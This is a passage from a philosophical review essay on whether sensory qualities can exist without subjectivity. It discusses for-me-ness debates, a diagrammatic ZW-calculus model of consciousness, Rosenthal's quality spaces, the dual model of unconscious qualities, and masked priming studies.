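Kriegel has his own explanation of why introspection misses for-me-ness. Normally we are aware of our experience only at the edge of attention, as we are of the soles of our shoes. When we introspect, this same awareness moves to the centre and reveals the rest of the experience. It doesn't reveal itself, because it is doing the revealing. He also thinks that we can't isolate for-me-ness by comparing experiences that have it with experiences that lack it, because every experience has it. He imagines people born with a tiny object in their necks that hums audibly all their lives. They could never pick out the hum by contrast, but if it stopped, their experience would change. For-me-ness would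 be even harder to isolate, because if it stopped, there would be no experience left.

If Kriegel is right, no experiment could compare a quality that is for someone with the same felt quality for no one. Such a comparison could therefore neither count against his view nor support it.

### Trivial or implausible?

Howell and Thompson (2016), in *Phenomenally Mine*, argue that talk of for-me-ness shifts between claims that nobody would dispute and claims that there is little reason to believe. For the claim to be substantial, they argue, for-me-ness must contribute to what an experience is like and must in some way present or refer to the self. Several common descriptions fail to meet these conditions. If "for me" means only that the experience is mine, the same is true of the activity in my liver. If it means that I have a special way of knowing about my experiences, this is true, but it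 may not be part of how they feel. If it means that I am conscious of my consciousness, that may be no more informative than saying that when I yell, I yell my yell.

Zahavi argues for the substantial version. Suppose you see a green apple, then a yellow lemon, and then remember the lemon. The object and the type of experience have changed, but he thinks all three experiences share the same first-personal character. Howell and Thompson agree that the experiences have something in common, because they are all experiences and all yours, but see no reason to think they share a *feel*. They say that even a constant hum in the background would not be enough, since something would have to make it a hum of me-ness and not of now-ness.

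They suspect that the sense of self appears only when we look for it. A tennis player returning a serve may have no such sense until she thinks about the shot afterwards. If she concludes that it was there all along, she could be making the same mistake as someone who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he opens the door. They also reject Kriegel's account of introspection because they think moving an awareness from the edge of attention to the centre should make it easier to find, not destroy it.

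The paper's demand that for-me-ness refer to the self is too strong for Kriegel's version. It is closer to a demand for what Guillot calls me-ness. Kriegel says that a subject need be aware only of her experiences, not of herself, so the tennis player can lose all sense of herself and still have experiences that are for her. But the paper's other condition does apply to Kriegel, since he insists that for-me-ness contributes to how experience feels.

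Millière, in *Constitutive Self-Consciousness*, examines the grammar behind that claim. In "there is something it is like for Ann to have a headache", the words "for Ann" can specify who has the headache and whom it is like something for. Millière takes the sentence to mean, roughly, that having the headache affects Ann in some experiential way. For-me-ness then amounts to the fact that a conscious state contributes to what things are like for its subject and not for anyone else.

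Millière's reading differs from the "deflationary" one that Zahavi and Kriegel reject, on which an experience is for me only in the sense that it occurs in me. A person's weight is also in that person, but it isn't like anything for Ann to weigh 60 kilograms. Millière's reading captures this difference between a headache and a weight without adding an awareness of the headache. Zahavi and Kriegel leave this option out when they offer a choice between an experience that is merely *in* me and one that I am aware of.

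Millière thinks Kriegel counts the same thing twice. We could invent the word "chromaticity" for having some colour or other, which is true of some objects and not others. But a full list of the colours on a painting would not include chromaticity. In the same way, he says, there being something it is like is not a component of *what* it is like. He accepts that every experience might include a background feeling of pure awareness, and might even depend on it, as an arch depends on its keystone. But that feeling would not be the same thing as there being something it is like, just as the keystone is not the same thing as the arch's stability.

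Some defenders of the stronger view argue that we can remember our experience of last night's concert as well as the concert itself, and that we can remember only what we were aware of. Millière asks how remembering a chord from Wagner's *Tristan und Isolde* as you heard it would differ from remembering your hearing of it. If they don't differ, awareness of the chord is enough to explain the memory.

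Kriegel replies to sceptics in general that they must either give another account of what all conscious states have in common or argue that these states have nothing in common. Millière's account is that they all contribute something or other to what it is like for their subject. This is a minimal account, but Kriegel's own comparison with scarlet and red suggests that a more substantial one is unnecessary, since red things need not share anything beyond being some shade of red.

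The thin reading also tightens the link between the two sides. There is something an experience is like for someone if and only if it is like something in particular for them. On Millière's account this is a matter of logic, whereas Kriegel's keystone is a real component, so he needs a further reason why it can't occur alone. But the logical link holds only for *felt* qualities, so it gives Polák no reason to give up unfelt ones.

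### The rival accounts of awareness

Barbieri (2022), in *The Debate on the Problem of For-Me-Ness*, classifies the theories of those who, unlike Millière, think that for-me-ness involves an awareness of one's experience. Barbieri starts from the claim that a mental state has for-me-ness if and only if its subject is suitably aware of that state. The theories differ over what this awareness consists in.

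| Position | What the awareness consists in | Includes the subject? | Is a representation? | Needs concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State reflectivism | A thought about the experience | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State non-conceptualism | An inner perception of the experience | No | Yes | No |
| State representationalism | The experience representing itself | No | Yes | No |
| State non-representationalism | The experience's direct awareness of itself | No | No | No |
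| Creature non-representationalism | The subject's direct awareness of herself | Yes | No | No |

Rosenthal is a state reflectivist, and William Lycan, who thinks we perceive our own mental states, is a state non-conceptualist. Kriegel is a state representationalist and Zahavi a state non-representationalist, so their joint defence of for-me-ness leaves open whether it is a kind of representation. Kenneth Williford first held Kriegel's position and later Zahavi's. Martine Nida-Rümelin is a creature non-representationalist. She thinks whenever something appears to a subject, the subject is also aware of herself as the one to whom it appears, and that no awareness belonging to the subject's mental states explains this.

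These differences affect whether quality and subjectivity can be separated. If the awareness is a separate thought or perception, the state it is about could occur without it, so whatever makes that state a sensation of blue rather than red could occur without being for anyone. If the awareness is built into the experience, as Kriegel and Zahavi think, this can't happen. Kriegel's position is less secure than Zahavi's, because he explains the built-in awareness as one part of a state representing another. If Levine is right that these parts are two states, Kriegel's theory becomes a version of Rosenthal's or Lycan's, and it no longer guarantees that quality and subjectivity occur together.

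## A mathematical model in which the two are defined together

Levine objected to Kriegel that a state built out of two parts may really be two states. Signorelli, Wang and Coecke (2021), in *Reasoning about conscious experience with axiomatic and graphical mathematics*, try to tie quality and subjectivity together without building a state out of parts. They treat the two as processes and describe how they combine, using equations from a diagram language for quantum computing. In their view, each process gets its identity from these equations, so the two are co-defined and we separate them only in our concepts.

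They begin with the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. They answer that the tree makes vibrations, but sound as a felt quality exists only if a conscious mind is ready to experience it. This is Searle's premise that qualities must be felt, and they cite him for the step from quality to subject. Since they assume that step, their model can't be evidence for it. The model could still contribute the step from subject to quality, which Searle did not argue for.

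### Boxes, wires and rules

The model uses *process theory*, a way of reasoning with diagrams. A box stands for a process, and its wires stand for the kinds of thing the process takes in and gives out. Signorelli and colleagues read their diagrams from top to bottom, so a box wired below another is a process that follows it in sequence. Boxes side by side are processes in parallel.

Suppose one cook washes and then chops carrots while another peels and then fries onions. We can describe this as two cooks each doing two jobs, or as two stages with two jobs in each. In symbols, (*f* ⊗ *g*) ∘ (*h* ⊗ *k*) = (*f* ∘ *h*) ⊗ (*g* ∘ *k*), where ∘ means "after" and ⊗ means "alongside". This equation needs a proof when written in a line, but both sides are the same picture when drawn as a diagram.

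A plain wire is the *identity*, a process that changes nothing. A box with no input is a *state*, and a box with no output is an *effect*. Wires can swap places, and they can bend so that an output becomes an input. Only the connections matter, so stretching or sliding a diagram doesn't change what it stands for.

A particular theory consists of a few basic processes, called *generators*, and some *rewriting rules*, which are pairs of diagrams that may replace each other. Two diagrams are equal if the rules turn one into the other. Signorelli and colleagues illustrate this with electronic logic, where the generators are AND, OR, NOT and a fan-out that duplicates a bit. One rule replaces an AND followed by a NOT with a NOT on each input followed by an OR. If both inputs are 1, the AND gives 1 and the NOT turns it into 0. In the replacement, the two NOTs give 0 and 0, so the OR gives 0.

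An *interpretation* assigns a definite operation to each generator, as truth tables do here. The rules are *sound* for an interpretation if every equation they yield is true in it, and *complete* if they yield every equation that is true in it.

### The processes of experience

In the model, a wire stands for a minimal experience with no distinctions in it yet, and the processes that transform experiences are experiences too. Signorelli and colleagues use three generators in addition to wires and their bends and swaps. The generators come from the *ZW-calculus*, which Hadzihasanovic devised in *A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation for Qubit Entanglement* (2015) to capture the relations between two kinds of quantum entanglement.

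The *qualitative process* is a white node with any number of wires. It carries a weight *r* from any commutative ring, a number system like the integers in which one can add, subtract and multiply in the usual way. The *subjective process* is a black node with one input wire and two or more output wires. The *distinction* is a special crossing of two wires, different from an ordinary swap.

A *bialgebra law* relates the white and black nodes. Merging two wires at a white node and then splitting the result at a black node is equal to splitting each wire at a black node, swapping the two middle branches, and merging the four branches in pairs at two white nodes.

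Signorelli and colleagues then state six postulates:

1. Connected qualitative processes fuse into one, and their weights *r* and *s* multiply to give *rs*.
2. Connected subjective processes also fuse into one.
3. Conscious experiences are compositions of qualitative and subjective processes.
4. Qualitative processes can cross a distinction, and subjective processes cannot.
5. A distinction creates a boundary between external and internal experiences.
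6. Conscious perception is a composition of all three processes, together with the changes that the rules allow.

They also define unity. A process is unified as long as nobody can write it as a diagram in disconnected pieces.

Their reason for calling the white node "qualitative" is odd. They point out that a diagram can display a fact such as associativity, (*a* ⋆ *b*) ⋆ *c* = *a* ⋆ (*b* ⋆ *c*), without specifying the operation ⋆ or the numbers it applies to, and they call such structure qualitative because it isn't quantitative. But adding integers is also associative, and a sum has no experiences, so "qualitative" in the sense of "without quantities" is a different idea from the felt quality of lemon.

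Something else must therefore connect the white node with felt quality. Signorelli and colleagues leave this connection mostly open and say they aren't attempting a complete interpretation. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, argue that the field lacked an explicit definition of when a mathematical structure is a structure *of* experience, and propose one.

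### The copy rule with numbers

In the standard interpretation of the ZW-calculus, each node is a matrix. *A non-anyonic qudit ZW-calculus* (Wang, 2021) gives this interpretation in a general form. In the simplest case, every wire carries 0, 1 or a weighted sum of the two.

| Process | 0 becomes | 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality with weight *r*, one wire in and one out | 0 | *r* · 1 |
| Subjectivity, one wire in and two out | 00 | 01 + 10 |

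The expression "01 + 10" is a sum of two terms, both of which are present. In the term 01, the left output carries 0 and the right output carries 1. In 10, the reverse holds. A number in front of a term is its weight, and a term with weight zero disappears.

The model's central rule, which Signorelli and colleagues call Experience 1, concerns a quality followed by a subjective process. It equals the subjective process followed by the same quality on each output. With *r* = 3 and an input of 1, the two orders give:

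- Quality first: 1 → 3 · 1 → 3(01 + 10).
- Subjectivity first: 1 → 01 + 10 → 3 · 01 + 3 · 10 = 3(01 + 10).

An input of 0 becomes 00 in either order, so the rule holds. It also holds when the quality node has two inputs (Experience 2 in the paper). If both inputs are 1, both sides of the bialgebra law equal 3(01 + 10).

Signorelli and colleagues describe the black node as making a "copy" of a quality so that other mental operations can use it. The node copies the weight in the sense that the weight appears once on one side of the equation and twice on the other, but the node doesn't copy the 1. If it did, 1 would become 11 and the rule would fail, because putting the quality first would give 3 · 11 and putting it second would give 9 · 11. The rule holds because each term has a 1 on only one of the two outputs.

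This affects what the node can represent. If a content is available for both speech and planning, we expect to find it in both at once. In the matrix interpretation, the white node produces this kind of copy when it branches, because it turns 1 into *r* · 11.

### What "co-defined" amounts to

Signorelli and colleagues take the copy rule to show that qualitative and subjective processes depend on each other. A qualitative process is an experience that a subjective process can copy, and a subjective process is one that can copy a qualitative process. They conclude that "the division between qualitative and subjective experience becomes conceptual".

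Each kind of node also has rules of its own. The first postulate is only about white nodes, and the second is only about black ones. In the table, the row for quality makes complete sense without the row for subjectivity. So the two kinds of node aren't defined together in the way buyers and sellers are.

The authors' idea is closer to what mathematicians call *implicit definition*, where a set of rules fixes several terms together and none has its own definition. They say that, strictly speaking, the generators don't model anything until rules relate them. This is a respectable way to define things, but it is too common to support their conclusion. The rules of electronic logic also relate AND to OR, and one can even replace either with the other by using NOT. Yet an engineer can build a circuit with AND gates and no OR gates, and the difference between the two kinds of gate is not merely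 conceptual.

The copy rule also doesn't show that a subject must have a quality. It says only that a subjective process *can* copy a quality, just as a photocopier can copy pages even when there is no page in it. Signorelli and colleagues come close to admitting this. They suggest that a subjective process combined with a distinction might be a basic conscious agent, with the potential for experience but no experience yet. So the model allows a subject without a quality, and such a subject doesn't count as conscious only because the third postulate requires both.

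Even that requirement excludes less than it seems to. Signorelli and colleagues say that a black node with one input and one output is just the identity, a plain wire. An identity can be inserted anywhere, so a diagram made only of white nodes equals a diagram with a black node in it. A white node of weight 1 on a single wire also changes nothing, so a diagram made only of black nodes equals one with a white node in it. If equal diagrams stand for the same thing, nearly every diagram already contains both processes. Signorelli and colleagues could answer that only branching nodes count, and their official definition of the black node does require at least two outputs. But then a diagram with only white nodes is still a valid diagram, and it fails to count as an experience because of the third postulate, not because of any equation.

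### The premise about access

The authors then draw a conclusion about experiments. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Qualitative and subjective processes are co-defined.
2. So the division between them is conceptual.
3. Qualitative processes correspond to phenomenal consciousness, and subjective processes correspond to access consciousness.
4. So it "might not be surprising" that experiments don't entirely separate phenomenal from access consciousness.

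The third step comes from the authors' interpretation of the diagrams, and nothing in the diagrams supports it. They first argue, with Searle, that an experience needs an "I" who owns it. They infer a boundary that contents must cross to become part of that person's experience, and they call this crossing conscious access. Later they match the white node with *phenomenal unity* and the black node with *access unity*, terms from Tim Bayne and David Chalmers. They acknowledge that the fourth step may be "an implication of the parallel".

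Without the third step, the model has no bearing on those experiments. Levine and Kriegel's distinction falls inside phenomenal consciousness. In Block's drill example, the noise was already loud for the woman before she became access-conscious of it at noon. If subjectivity is access, that description contradicts itself, because the noise could not be loud for her without her having access to it. Signorelli and colleagues would have to say either that she had access to the noise all along or that she didn't experience it before noon. Either answer could be right, but someone can accept every equation in the model and still reject both.

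Some representationalists defend the identification, but Signorelli and colleagues give no argument for it. Their image of copying for other mental operations describes access well but subjective character poorly, because a content could be available to many operations without being like anything for anyone.

The second step is also hard to reconcile with an earlier passage. When the paper introduces phenomenal and access consciousness, it says that the difference "is not only conceptual", because the two seem to have different brain signatures, and that the model's assumptions match this empirical division. A few pages later, it treats the division as only conceptual. The authors might reconcile the passages by saying that one experience can depend on two brain mechanisms that always work together, much as Bayne proposed for the cortex and the thalamus. But then the two don't separate because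 of how the brain works, and no diagram can guarantee that an injury will never disrupt one mechanism and spare the other.

### What crosses the boundary

The main demonstration of the model is a proof that nobody can fully read another person's experience. Under the third and sixth postulates, perceiving something involves a quality, a subjective process and a distinction. The distinction, by the fifth, puts a boundary between what is internal and what is external to the perceiver. The fourth lets qualities cross this boundary but not subjective processes. Another person's subjective process therefore remains external to the perceiver, who never has the whole of that person's experience.

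The proof is valid, but the fourth postulate already contains most of the conclusion. Anyone who doubted that experiences are private in this way would doubt the postulate for the same reason.

The proof also depends on a difference between quality and subjectivity, since quality crosses the boundary and subjectivity doesn't. This is awkward for a model in which the two can't be separated. One could reply that a quality which crosses the boundary meets the perceiver's own subjective process at once, so it always has a subject. This seems a fair reply. It implies that a quality isn't tied to the subject in whom it started, which is harmless if "quality" means a kind of feel that many people can have.

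Signorelli and colleagues make an exception in one rule, which allows a subjective process to have two outputs but introduces a second distinction. They compare this to learning about someone's experience from what she says, which adds distinctions that weren't in the original experience. For this reason they prefer to call experience "personal", a term they take from the neuroscientist Francisco Varela, rather than "private".

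The matrix interpretation supports only part of the fourth postulate. In that interpretation, the distinction swaps two wires and, if both carry 1, adds a minus sign. A weight on a single wire can slide through the crossing: with weight 3 and two wires carrying 1, the result is −3 · 11 whether the weight comes before or after. But when a node branches, the colours behave the opposite way from what the postulate suggests. Suppose a second wire carrying 1 crosses the input of a black node, which adds one minus sign. If it crosses the two outputs instead, it meets exactly one 1 in each term, so there is still one minus sign and the results agree, even though the paper treats this case as the exception. If the branching node is white, the second wire meets a 1 on both outputs, so the two minus signs cancel and the results disagree.

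In this interpretation, a branching subjective process can pass the boundary but a branching quality can't. The authors don't offer the matrices as an account of experience, so they could look for another interpretation that suits their postulate better, but they haven't given one.

### The same equations for qubits

A *qubit* is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and can be in a weighted sum of 0 and 1. The ZW-calculus describes qubits when its weights are complex numbers. *Graphical Calculi and their Conjecture Synthesis* (2020) notes that the rules stay sound and complete when the weights come from any commutative ring. The rules therefore describe a large family of systems and don't identify any of them as mental. Signorelli and colleagues don't claim that the calculus is complete for consciousness, since that would mean there was "nothing more to consciousness than there is to a qubit".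 They use a fragment of it, and hope that careful study of experience will lead to a richer set of rules.

The comparison with qubits shows, however, that equations of this form can relate two things that occur apart. The white node corresponds to the GHZ state of three qubits, 000 + 111, and the black node to the W state, 001 + 010 + 100. *The compositional structure of multipartite quantum entanglement* (Coecke and Kissinger, 2010) describes these as representatives of the only two classes of three-way entanglement that qubits have. Operations on the separate qubits can't turn either state into the other, and a physicist can prepare one without the other. Yet the copy rule and the bialgebra law still hold. So if quality and subjectivity can't occur apart, something besides the equations must explain why.

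Coecke and Kissinger's work also reveals a mistake in the 2021 model, where Signorelli and colleagues say that the white and black nodes each form a *special Frobenius algebra*. A Frobenius algebra consists of a way to split a wire and a way to merge two wires. Merging two wires and then splitting the result must be equivalent to splitting one of the wires and merging one of its branches with the other wire. The algebra is special if splitting a wire and then merging the branches gives back a plain wire. The white node meets this condition, since with weight 1 it turns 1 into 11 and then back into 1.

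With the black node, splitting and then merging does not always return the original state. In Wang's matrices, the black merging node is the splitting node in reverse, so 01 and 10 both become 1, 00 becomes 0, and 11 disappears. Splitting 1 gives 01 + 10, and merging that gives twice 1. This pair of nodes also fails the Frobenius condition. If two wires both carry 1, merging them first leaves nothing, while splitting one and merging a branch with the other leaves 11.

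Adopting "special" as a rule here would make weight 2 equal weight 1. Subtracting 1 from both sides would then make weight 1 equal weight 0, and multiplying both sides by any *r* would make every weight equal 0. The weights of different qualities could then no longer differ in the model.

Coecke and Kissinger had used a different merging node, which does satisfy the Frobenius condition. It turns 11 into 1 and turns 01 and 10 into 0, while 00 disappears. With this node, splitting 1 and then merging gives twice the state 0, and doing the same to 0 gives nothing. They coined the term *anti-special* for such algebras, and proved that on a single qubit the special ones correspond to GHZ states and the anti-special ones to W states. So no choice of merging node will make the black node special. Coecke co-wrote both papers, and the later one cites the earlier, so the claim is probably a slip. The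 copy rule and the privacy proof don't depend on the claim.

The slip is more interesting because it obscures a point about unity. In an anti-special algebra, a loop made by splitting and merging cuts the diagram into two unconnected pieces, because the only possible output is 0, whatever the input. Something similar happens when a black node splits a wire and a white node merges the branches. An input of 1 becomes 01 + 10, which then vanishes, while an input of 0 stays 0. Wang remarks that two wires between a white node and a black node are enough to disconnect them.

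Signorelli and colleagues include this disconnection among their rules. They interpret the two pieces as a subjective state and a subjective effect, perhaps a voluntary action. But the diagram is a composition of a quality and a subjective process, so it is a conscious experience by the third postulate, yet it has no unity by their definition. Searle argued that a state with a quality and a subject must be unified. Signorelli and colleagues have to give up either their definition of unity or the idea that every composition of the two processes is an experience.

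### Co-dependence in Yogacara Buddhism

The idea that conscious processes define each other came from an earlier model, which Signorelli and Wang presented in *A Compositional model of Consciousness based on subjectivity* (2020). They published a revised version in 2021. The model is based on Yogacara, a school of Mahayana Buddhism that distinguishes three natures of existence: what people construct in imagination, what arises from causes and conditions, and an ultimate reality that never changes. Signorelli and Wang place consciousness in the second, which Yogacara texts call the *other-dependent* nature. They contrast consciousness with physical particles, which people usually take to exist independently.

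The school also recognises eight kinds of consciousness. Five belong to the senses, and the others are mental consciousness, a "thought-centre", and a storehouse consciousness called *alaya*. Each has a *perceived* and a *perceiving* division. These divisions resemble an object and a subject more than a quality and a subject, so the two models divide experience slightly differently.

The mathematics is a relative of the ZW-calculus with green and red nodes and a triangle. Signorelli and Wang say that its generators "are not specified by themselves" and that each is specified by the others. This overstates things in the same way as the later claim about quality and subjectivity. One of their rules fuses two green nodes and multiplies their weights without involving any other generator, and they give every generator its own matrix.

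The dependence is also more general. The revised version's example is that an experience of red makes sense only if there are experiences of other colours, such as green and blue. If that is right, qualities depend on other qualities, as they do in Forti's account, but it doesn't follow that any of them depends on a subject. The revised version draws no line between subject and quality, and treats every generator as a conscious process. The two are inseparable in this version because it never distinguishes them, whereas the model with white and black nodes first distinguishes them and then has to bring them back together.

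Signorelli and Wang's one worked application does not include a subject. It addresses the *binding problem*, which is how the brain keeps track of which colour goes with which shape. They write a square as 0 and a triangle as 1, then green as 0 and red as 1. A green square is 00 and a red triangle is 11, and someone who sees both has the state 00 + 11. One generator turns each pair into a single number, so this state becomes 0 + 3. A red square with a green triangle would give 1 + 2, so the two scenes stay distinct.

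But the two objects were already distinct in the input, since 00 + 11 specifies which colour goes with which shape. If the brain recorded "square and triangle" and "green and red" separately, combining the records would give 00 + 01 + 10 + 11, which contains all four possible objects, and the generator would not remove the two wrong ones. The hard part of the problem is explaining how the brain gets from separate records to the right pairs.

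### Rules in place of mechanisms

Signorelli later defended this style of theory more generally. In *We need to explain subjective experience*, Signorelli, Cea and Prentner (2026) argue that the explanation of experience may not be mechanistic, meaning that it may not show how parts of the brain produce experience. They criticize integrated information theory, which treats experience as the most basic thing there is but explains it by the causal structure of a physical system. They think this is backwards, because when water is explained as H₂O, the molecules that explain the water are also more fundamental than it.

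They propose three alternative kinds of explanation. Autonomy-based explanations appeal to how a living thing's overall organisation constrains its parts. Process explanations treat change and relations as basic, whereas most theories start with things and their properties. Mathematical explanations show that something must be so, or can't be so, whatever the mechanism. The authors compare these to the rules of football, which describe the game and make it possible without causing any particular pass.

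Their classic example of a mathematical explanation is the seven bridges of Königsberg. Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could walk across all seven without crossing at least one twice. A walker who enters a piece of land by one bridge has to leave it by another, so every piece of land except the first and the last must have an even number of bridges. In Königsberg, all four pieces of land had an odd number. Signorelli, Cea and Prentner cite the 2021 proof about other people's experience as a "toy" example of the same sort of result.

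The two proofs have the same form, but Euler could count the bridges. Nobody can count the subjective processes that fail to cross a distinction, so the postulates need other evidence. The football comparison doesn't help, because people set football's rules by agreement. Signorelli, Cea and Prentner want researchers to validate such axioms with phenomenological methods, which are disciplined ways of describing experience from the first person. These methods might show that the model's postulates fit people's experiences, but they are much less suited to testing whether a quality could occur without a subject, because a person can describe only what she experienced.

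## The opposing view that sensory qualities can be unconscious

If people can describe only what they experienced, their descriptions can't reveal qualities they didn't feel. Rosenthal (2023), in *Qualities and Consciousness*, argues that introspection isn't the only way to learn about qualities. We often know from someone's behaviour that she is in pain. Perceivers also use qualities to tell things apart, and an experimenter can test that ability without asking them what their experience is like.

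### Finding a quality by its place

*Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities* (Rosenthal, 2025) describes how to construct a map called a *quality space*. Two stimuli are *just noticeably different* for someone if she can tell them apart, but couldn't if they were physically any closer. In practice, she counts as telling them apart if she indicates a difference on a set share of trials, sometimes half. The experimenter starts with one stimulus, finds its just noticeably different neighbours, then finds theirs, and works outwards until a further change produces something she can't perceive at all, which marks a boundary of the space. The quality space for colour has three dimensions, because colours vary in hue, saturation and brightness.

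Suppose an experimenter takes Ana from a red light to a green one by way of orange and yellow. She needs 4 steps to get from red to orange, 5 more to reach yellow and 6 more to reach green. If no shorter route exists, the distances between the four colours are:

| | Red | Orange | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| Orange | 4 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Yellow | 9 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
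| Green | 15 | 11 | 6 | 0 |

Orange is more similar to red than to green because fewer steps separate them. On Rosenthal's theory, the quality of Ana's state when she sees the orange light is the one with orange's place in this pattern. The steps are between lights rather than sensations. Rosenthal avoids asking people how similar two colours look because the experimenter can control the lights, but nobody can check independently whether a person has the same quality on two occasions.

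The theory also applies to the inverted qualia case. Suppose Ben's qualities are inverted, so that red lights produce in him the quality that green lights produce in Ana. He would then need only 6 steps between red and yellow, while Ana needs 9, and a test would reveal the difference. If there were 9 steps on each side of yellow, no such test could reveal the inversion. Rosenthal replies that a creature with a symmetrical space couldn't distinguish the colours on one side from those on the other. That seems wrong, since the two ends would be 18 steps apart. His claim that no known sense has a symmetrical space is more plausible.

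Another difficulty comes from Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist Mary, who grows up seeing only black, white and grey, and then sees something red. Her new red is far more than one step from anything she has seen, so no actual steps connect it to the rest of her space. Rosenthal answers that gradually more saturated reds lie between grey and her red, and that her visual system could distinguish some of them. The place of her red in the space then depends on discriminations she could make but never has.

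The method does not require the perceiver to be aware of seeing the lights. A correct guess or a faster response is as good a sign that she registered a difference as her saying so. Rosenthal cites an experiment by Diana Raffman, who showed people neighbouring colour patches that were either identical or differed by less than they could consciously notice. Whenever they judged two neighbours the same, they adjusted a disc to match them. Their settings shifted more or less steadily with the wavelengths, although they had reported no difference. Rosenthal concludes that the conscious states had an unconscious qualitative side. But the patches were all in plain view, so the colours may have looked slightly different to the participants even though their judgements were too coarse to reflect it.

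### How a thought makes a quality conscious

If qualities aren't conscious by nature, something else has to make them so. Rosenthal starts from the idea that a state isn't conscious if the person is wholly unaware of being in it. On his *higher-order thought* theory, a person becomes aware of a state by having a thought that she is in it. The thought represents the state by its place in the quality space, so Ana is aware of being in a state that is closer to the red sensation than to the green one. The thought usually isn't conscious, because that would take a further thought about it. Ana's awareness of her sensation seems immediate to her because she doesn't notice any inference behind it.

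Levine and Karen Neander asked what happens if someone has a red quality but has a thought that she is in a green state. Rosenthal answers that for her it would be like seeing green. She would sincerely report green, but the red quality would still affect her behaviour, for example by speeding up her response to something red.

Rosenthal thinks this has actually happened. John Grimes changed pictures while viewers' eyes were jumping from one point to another, when almost no new visual information reaches the cortex. In one picture a large central object turned from green to red, and 18 per cent of viewers missed it. Their visual cortex was by then receiving red input, but Rosenthal argues they still took themselves to be seeing green. The viewers might instead have been experiencing red without noticing that anything had changed. Rosenthal says a recent replication counts against this, because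 viewers who missed a change were often still aware of the old content.

If the thought alone determines what an experience is like, as Rosenthal holds, then the felt greenness and its being green *for her* both come from the thought, and neither occurs without the other. Only the underlying red state can occur without the thought, and it counts as red because of its role in telling things apart. So Rosenthal agrees with Searle that a *felt* quality cannot exist without a subject who feels it.

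### Marvan and Polák's dual model

Tomáš Marvan and Michal Polák treat unconscious qualities as more like felt ones. *Unitary and Dual Models of Phenomenal Consciousness* (2017) opposes the *unitary* view, on which producing a quality and making it conscious are the same thing. In their *dual* model, one process forms the quality, and this process differs for colours, smells and pains. A second process makes the quality conscious. It works the same way for all the senses and has no quality of its own.

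Marvan (2024), in *The Brain-Based Argument for Unconscious Sensory Qualities*, says that Rosenthal's qualities have little in common with what people normally call qualities. Marvan holds that the same state, with the same redness, can be conscious at one time and unconscious at another, and that what it is like to see red is just that redness plus its being conscious.

*How to Mitigate the Hard Problem by Adopting the Dual Theory* (Polák and Marvan, 2019) summarises four arguments for the model. The conceptual argument uses Rosenthal's example of someone who has been in pain for hours but is distracted from it for a while. It makes sense to say that she was in pain throughout. Polák and Marvan claim only that unconscious pain is a coherent idea, and the example supports that. A unitarist can still say that the injury or the activity in her nerves lasted throughout, but the pain did not.

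They argue on methodological grounds that researchers who want to isolate consciousness should compare states that differ only in being conscious. The dual model allows such pairs. On the unitary view, they say, the conscious state also has a quality that the unconscious one lacks, so two things change at once. But if quality and consciousness are the same thing, only one thing changes. The convenience of an experimental design is also weak evidence that the states it requires exist.

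The neuropsychological argument rests on a patient with *neglect*, a condition in which brain damage leaves people unaware of one side of what is in front of them. John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed her drawings of two houses, identical except for flames coming from one of them on the side she neglected. She insisted that the houses were the same, yet repeatedly said she would rather live in the one that wasn't burning. Polák and Marvan infer that her brain formed a full qualitative picture of the fire, which guided her choice without becoming conscious. Her choices show that the flames influenced her, but a crude signal that something was wrong with one house could have had the same effect without a picture of flames.

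For their neural argument, Polák and Marvan use Victor Lamme's theory of vision, in which signals first sweep forward through the visual areas and then, in some cases, higher areas send signals back to lower ones. They propose that the forward sweep forms the quality and the feedback makes it conscious. The timing fits their model, but it fits equally well with the view that there is no quality until the feedback arrives.

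Marvan's 2024 paper strengthens the neural argument with evidence from specialised brain areas. One area responds more strongly to faces than to anything else and seems to help produce the conscious experience of a face. Patients like those Bayne mentions, who miss an object on one side when another appears on the opposite side, can miss a face in this way, but the face still strongly activates this area. Marvan concludes that the area produces the same facial quality whether or not the patient is conscious of it.

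Unseen stimuli usually produce somewhat weaker activity than seen ones, which might mean that their qualities are fainter. Marvan suggests that the activity is weaker only because the process that makes qualities conscious isn't contributing to it. Another possibility is that the face area only prepares information that later areas turn into a quality. Marvan replies that the parietal areas involved in conscious sight are also active in touch and emotion, so they don't seem specific enough to produce the look of a face, but he admits that he can't rule this possibility out.

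### Consciousness with nothing to be conscious of

Polák holds that a quality can be unconscious, but that consciousness always needs a quality. Polák and Marvan allow that the second process might become active with no quality to work on, but they say this "would in fact feel like nothing". It would not produce a bare awareness, because on their account the process has no conscious features until it combines with a quality.

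Polák later attributed vividness to all conscious experience, which makes this harder to maintain. He says vividness depends on how awake the person is and doesn't come from what she perceives. If vividness is itself felt and comes from within, it isn't obvious why an alert person with no sensory qualities would feel nothing.

### A colour that nobody saw

Much of the evidence for unconscious qualities comes from *masked priming*. A *prime* is a stimulus that changes how quickly people respond to a later one. If a disc appears very briefly and a ring that fits around it follows at the right interval, people often don't see the disc, but its colour can still speed up or slow their response to the ring.

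In *Colour constancy for an unseen surface*, Norman, Akins and colleagues used this method to test whether the visual system registers the surface colour of an unseen disc or the colour of the light coming from it. These can differ. White paper reflects yellowish light by candlelight, for example, but people still see it as white. To separate the two, the experimenters showed the disc in simulated sunlight and the ring in simulated daylight. The disc had the same surface colour as a blue ring, but the light coming from it matched the light from a green ring. The disc should therefore help people identify the green ring if priming depends on the light, and the blue ring if it depends on the surface.

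Ten people identified the colour of the ring as quickly as they could. On half the trials, the disc appeared for 12.5 or 37.5 milliseconds, starting 50 milliseconds before the ring. In later sessions, the same people judged whether a disc had been present. The table shows the advantage of the ring with the matching surface over the ring with the matching light, and a detection score where zero means guessing.

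| Version | Advantage, short disc | Detection, short disc | Advantage, long disc | Detection, long disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8 ms | −0.006 | 31.4 ms | 0.186 |
| Unpredictable change of lighting | 69.5 ms | 0.000 | 43.6 ms | 0.159 |
| Dark borders around the ring | 14.2 ms | −0.057 | 28.9 ms | 0.038 |

The unpredictable lighting kept people from learning to anticipate the change, and the dark borders removed the contrast that both disc and ring had with the background. None of the detection scores differed significantly from zero, though two people in each of the first two versions could detect the longer disc. The short disc is better evidence because nobody could detect it, yet it still primed the ring with the matching surface.

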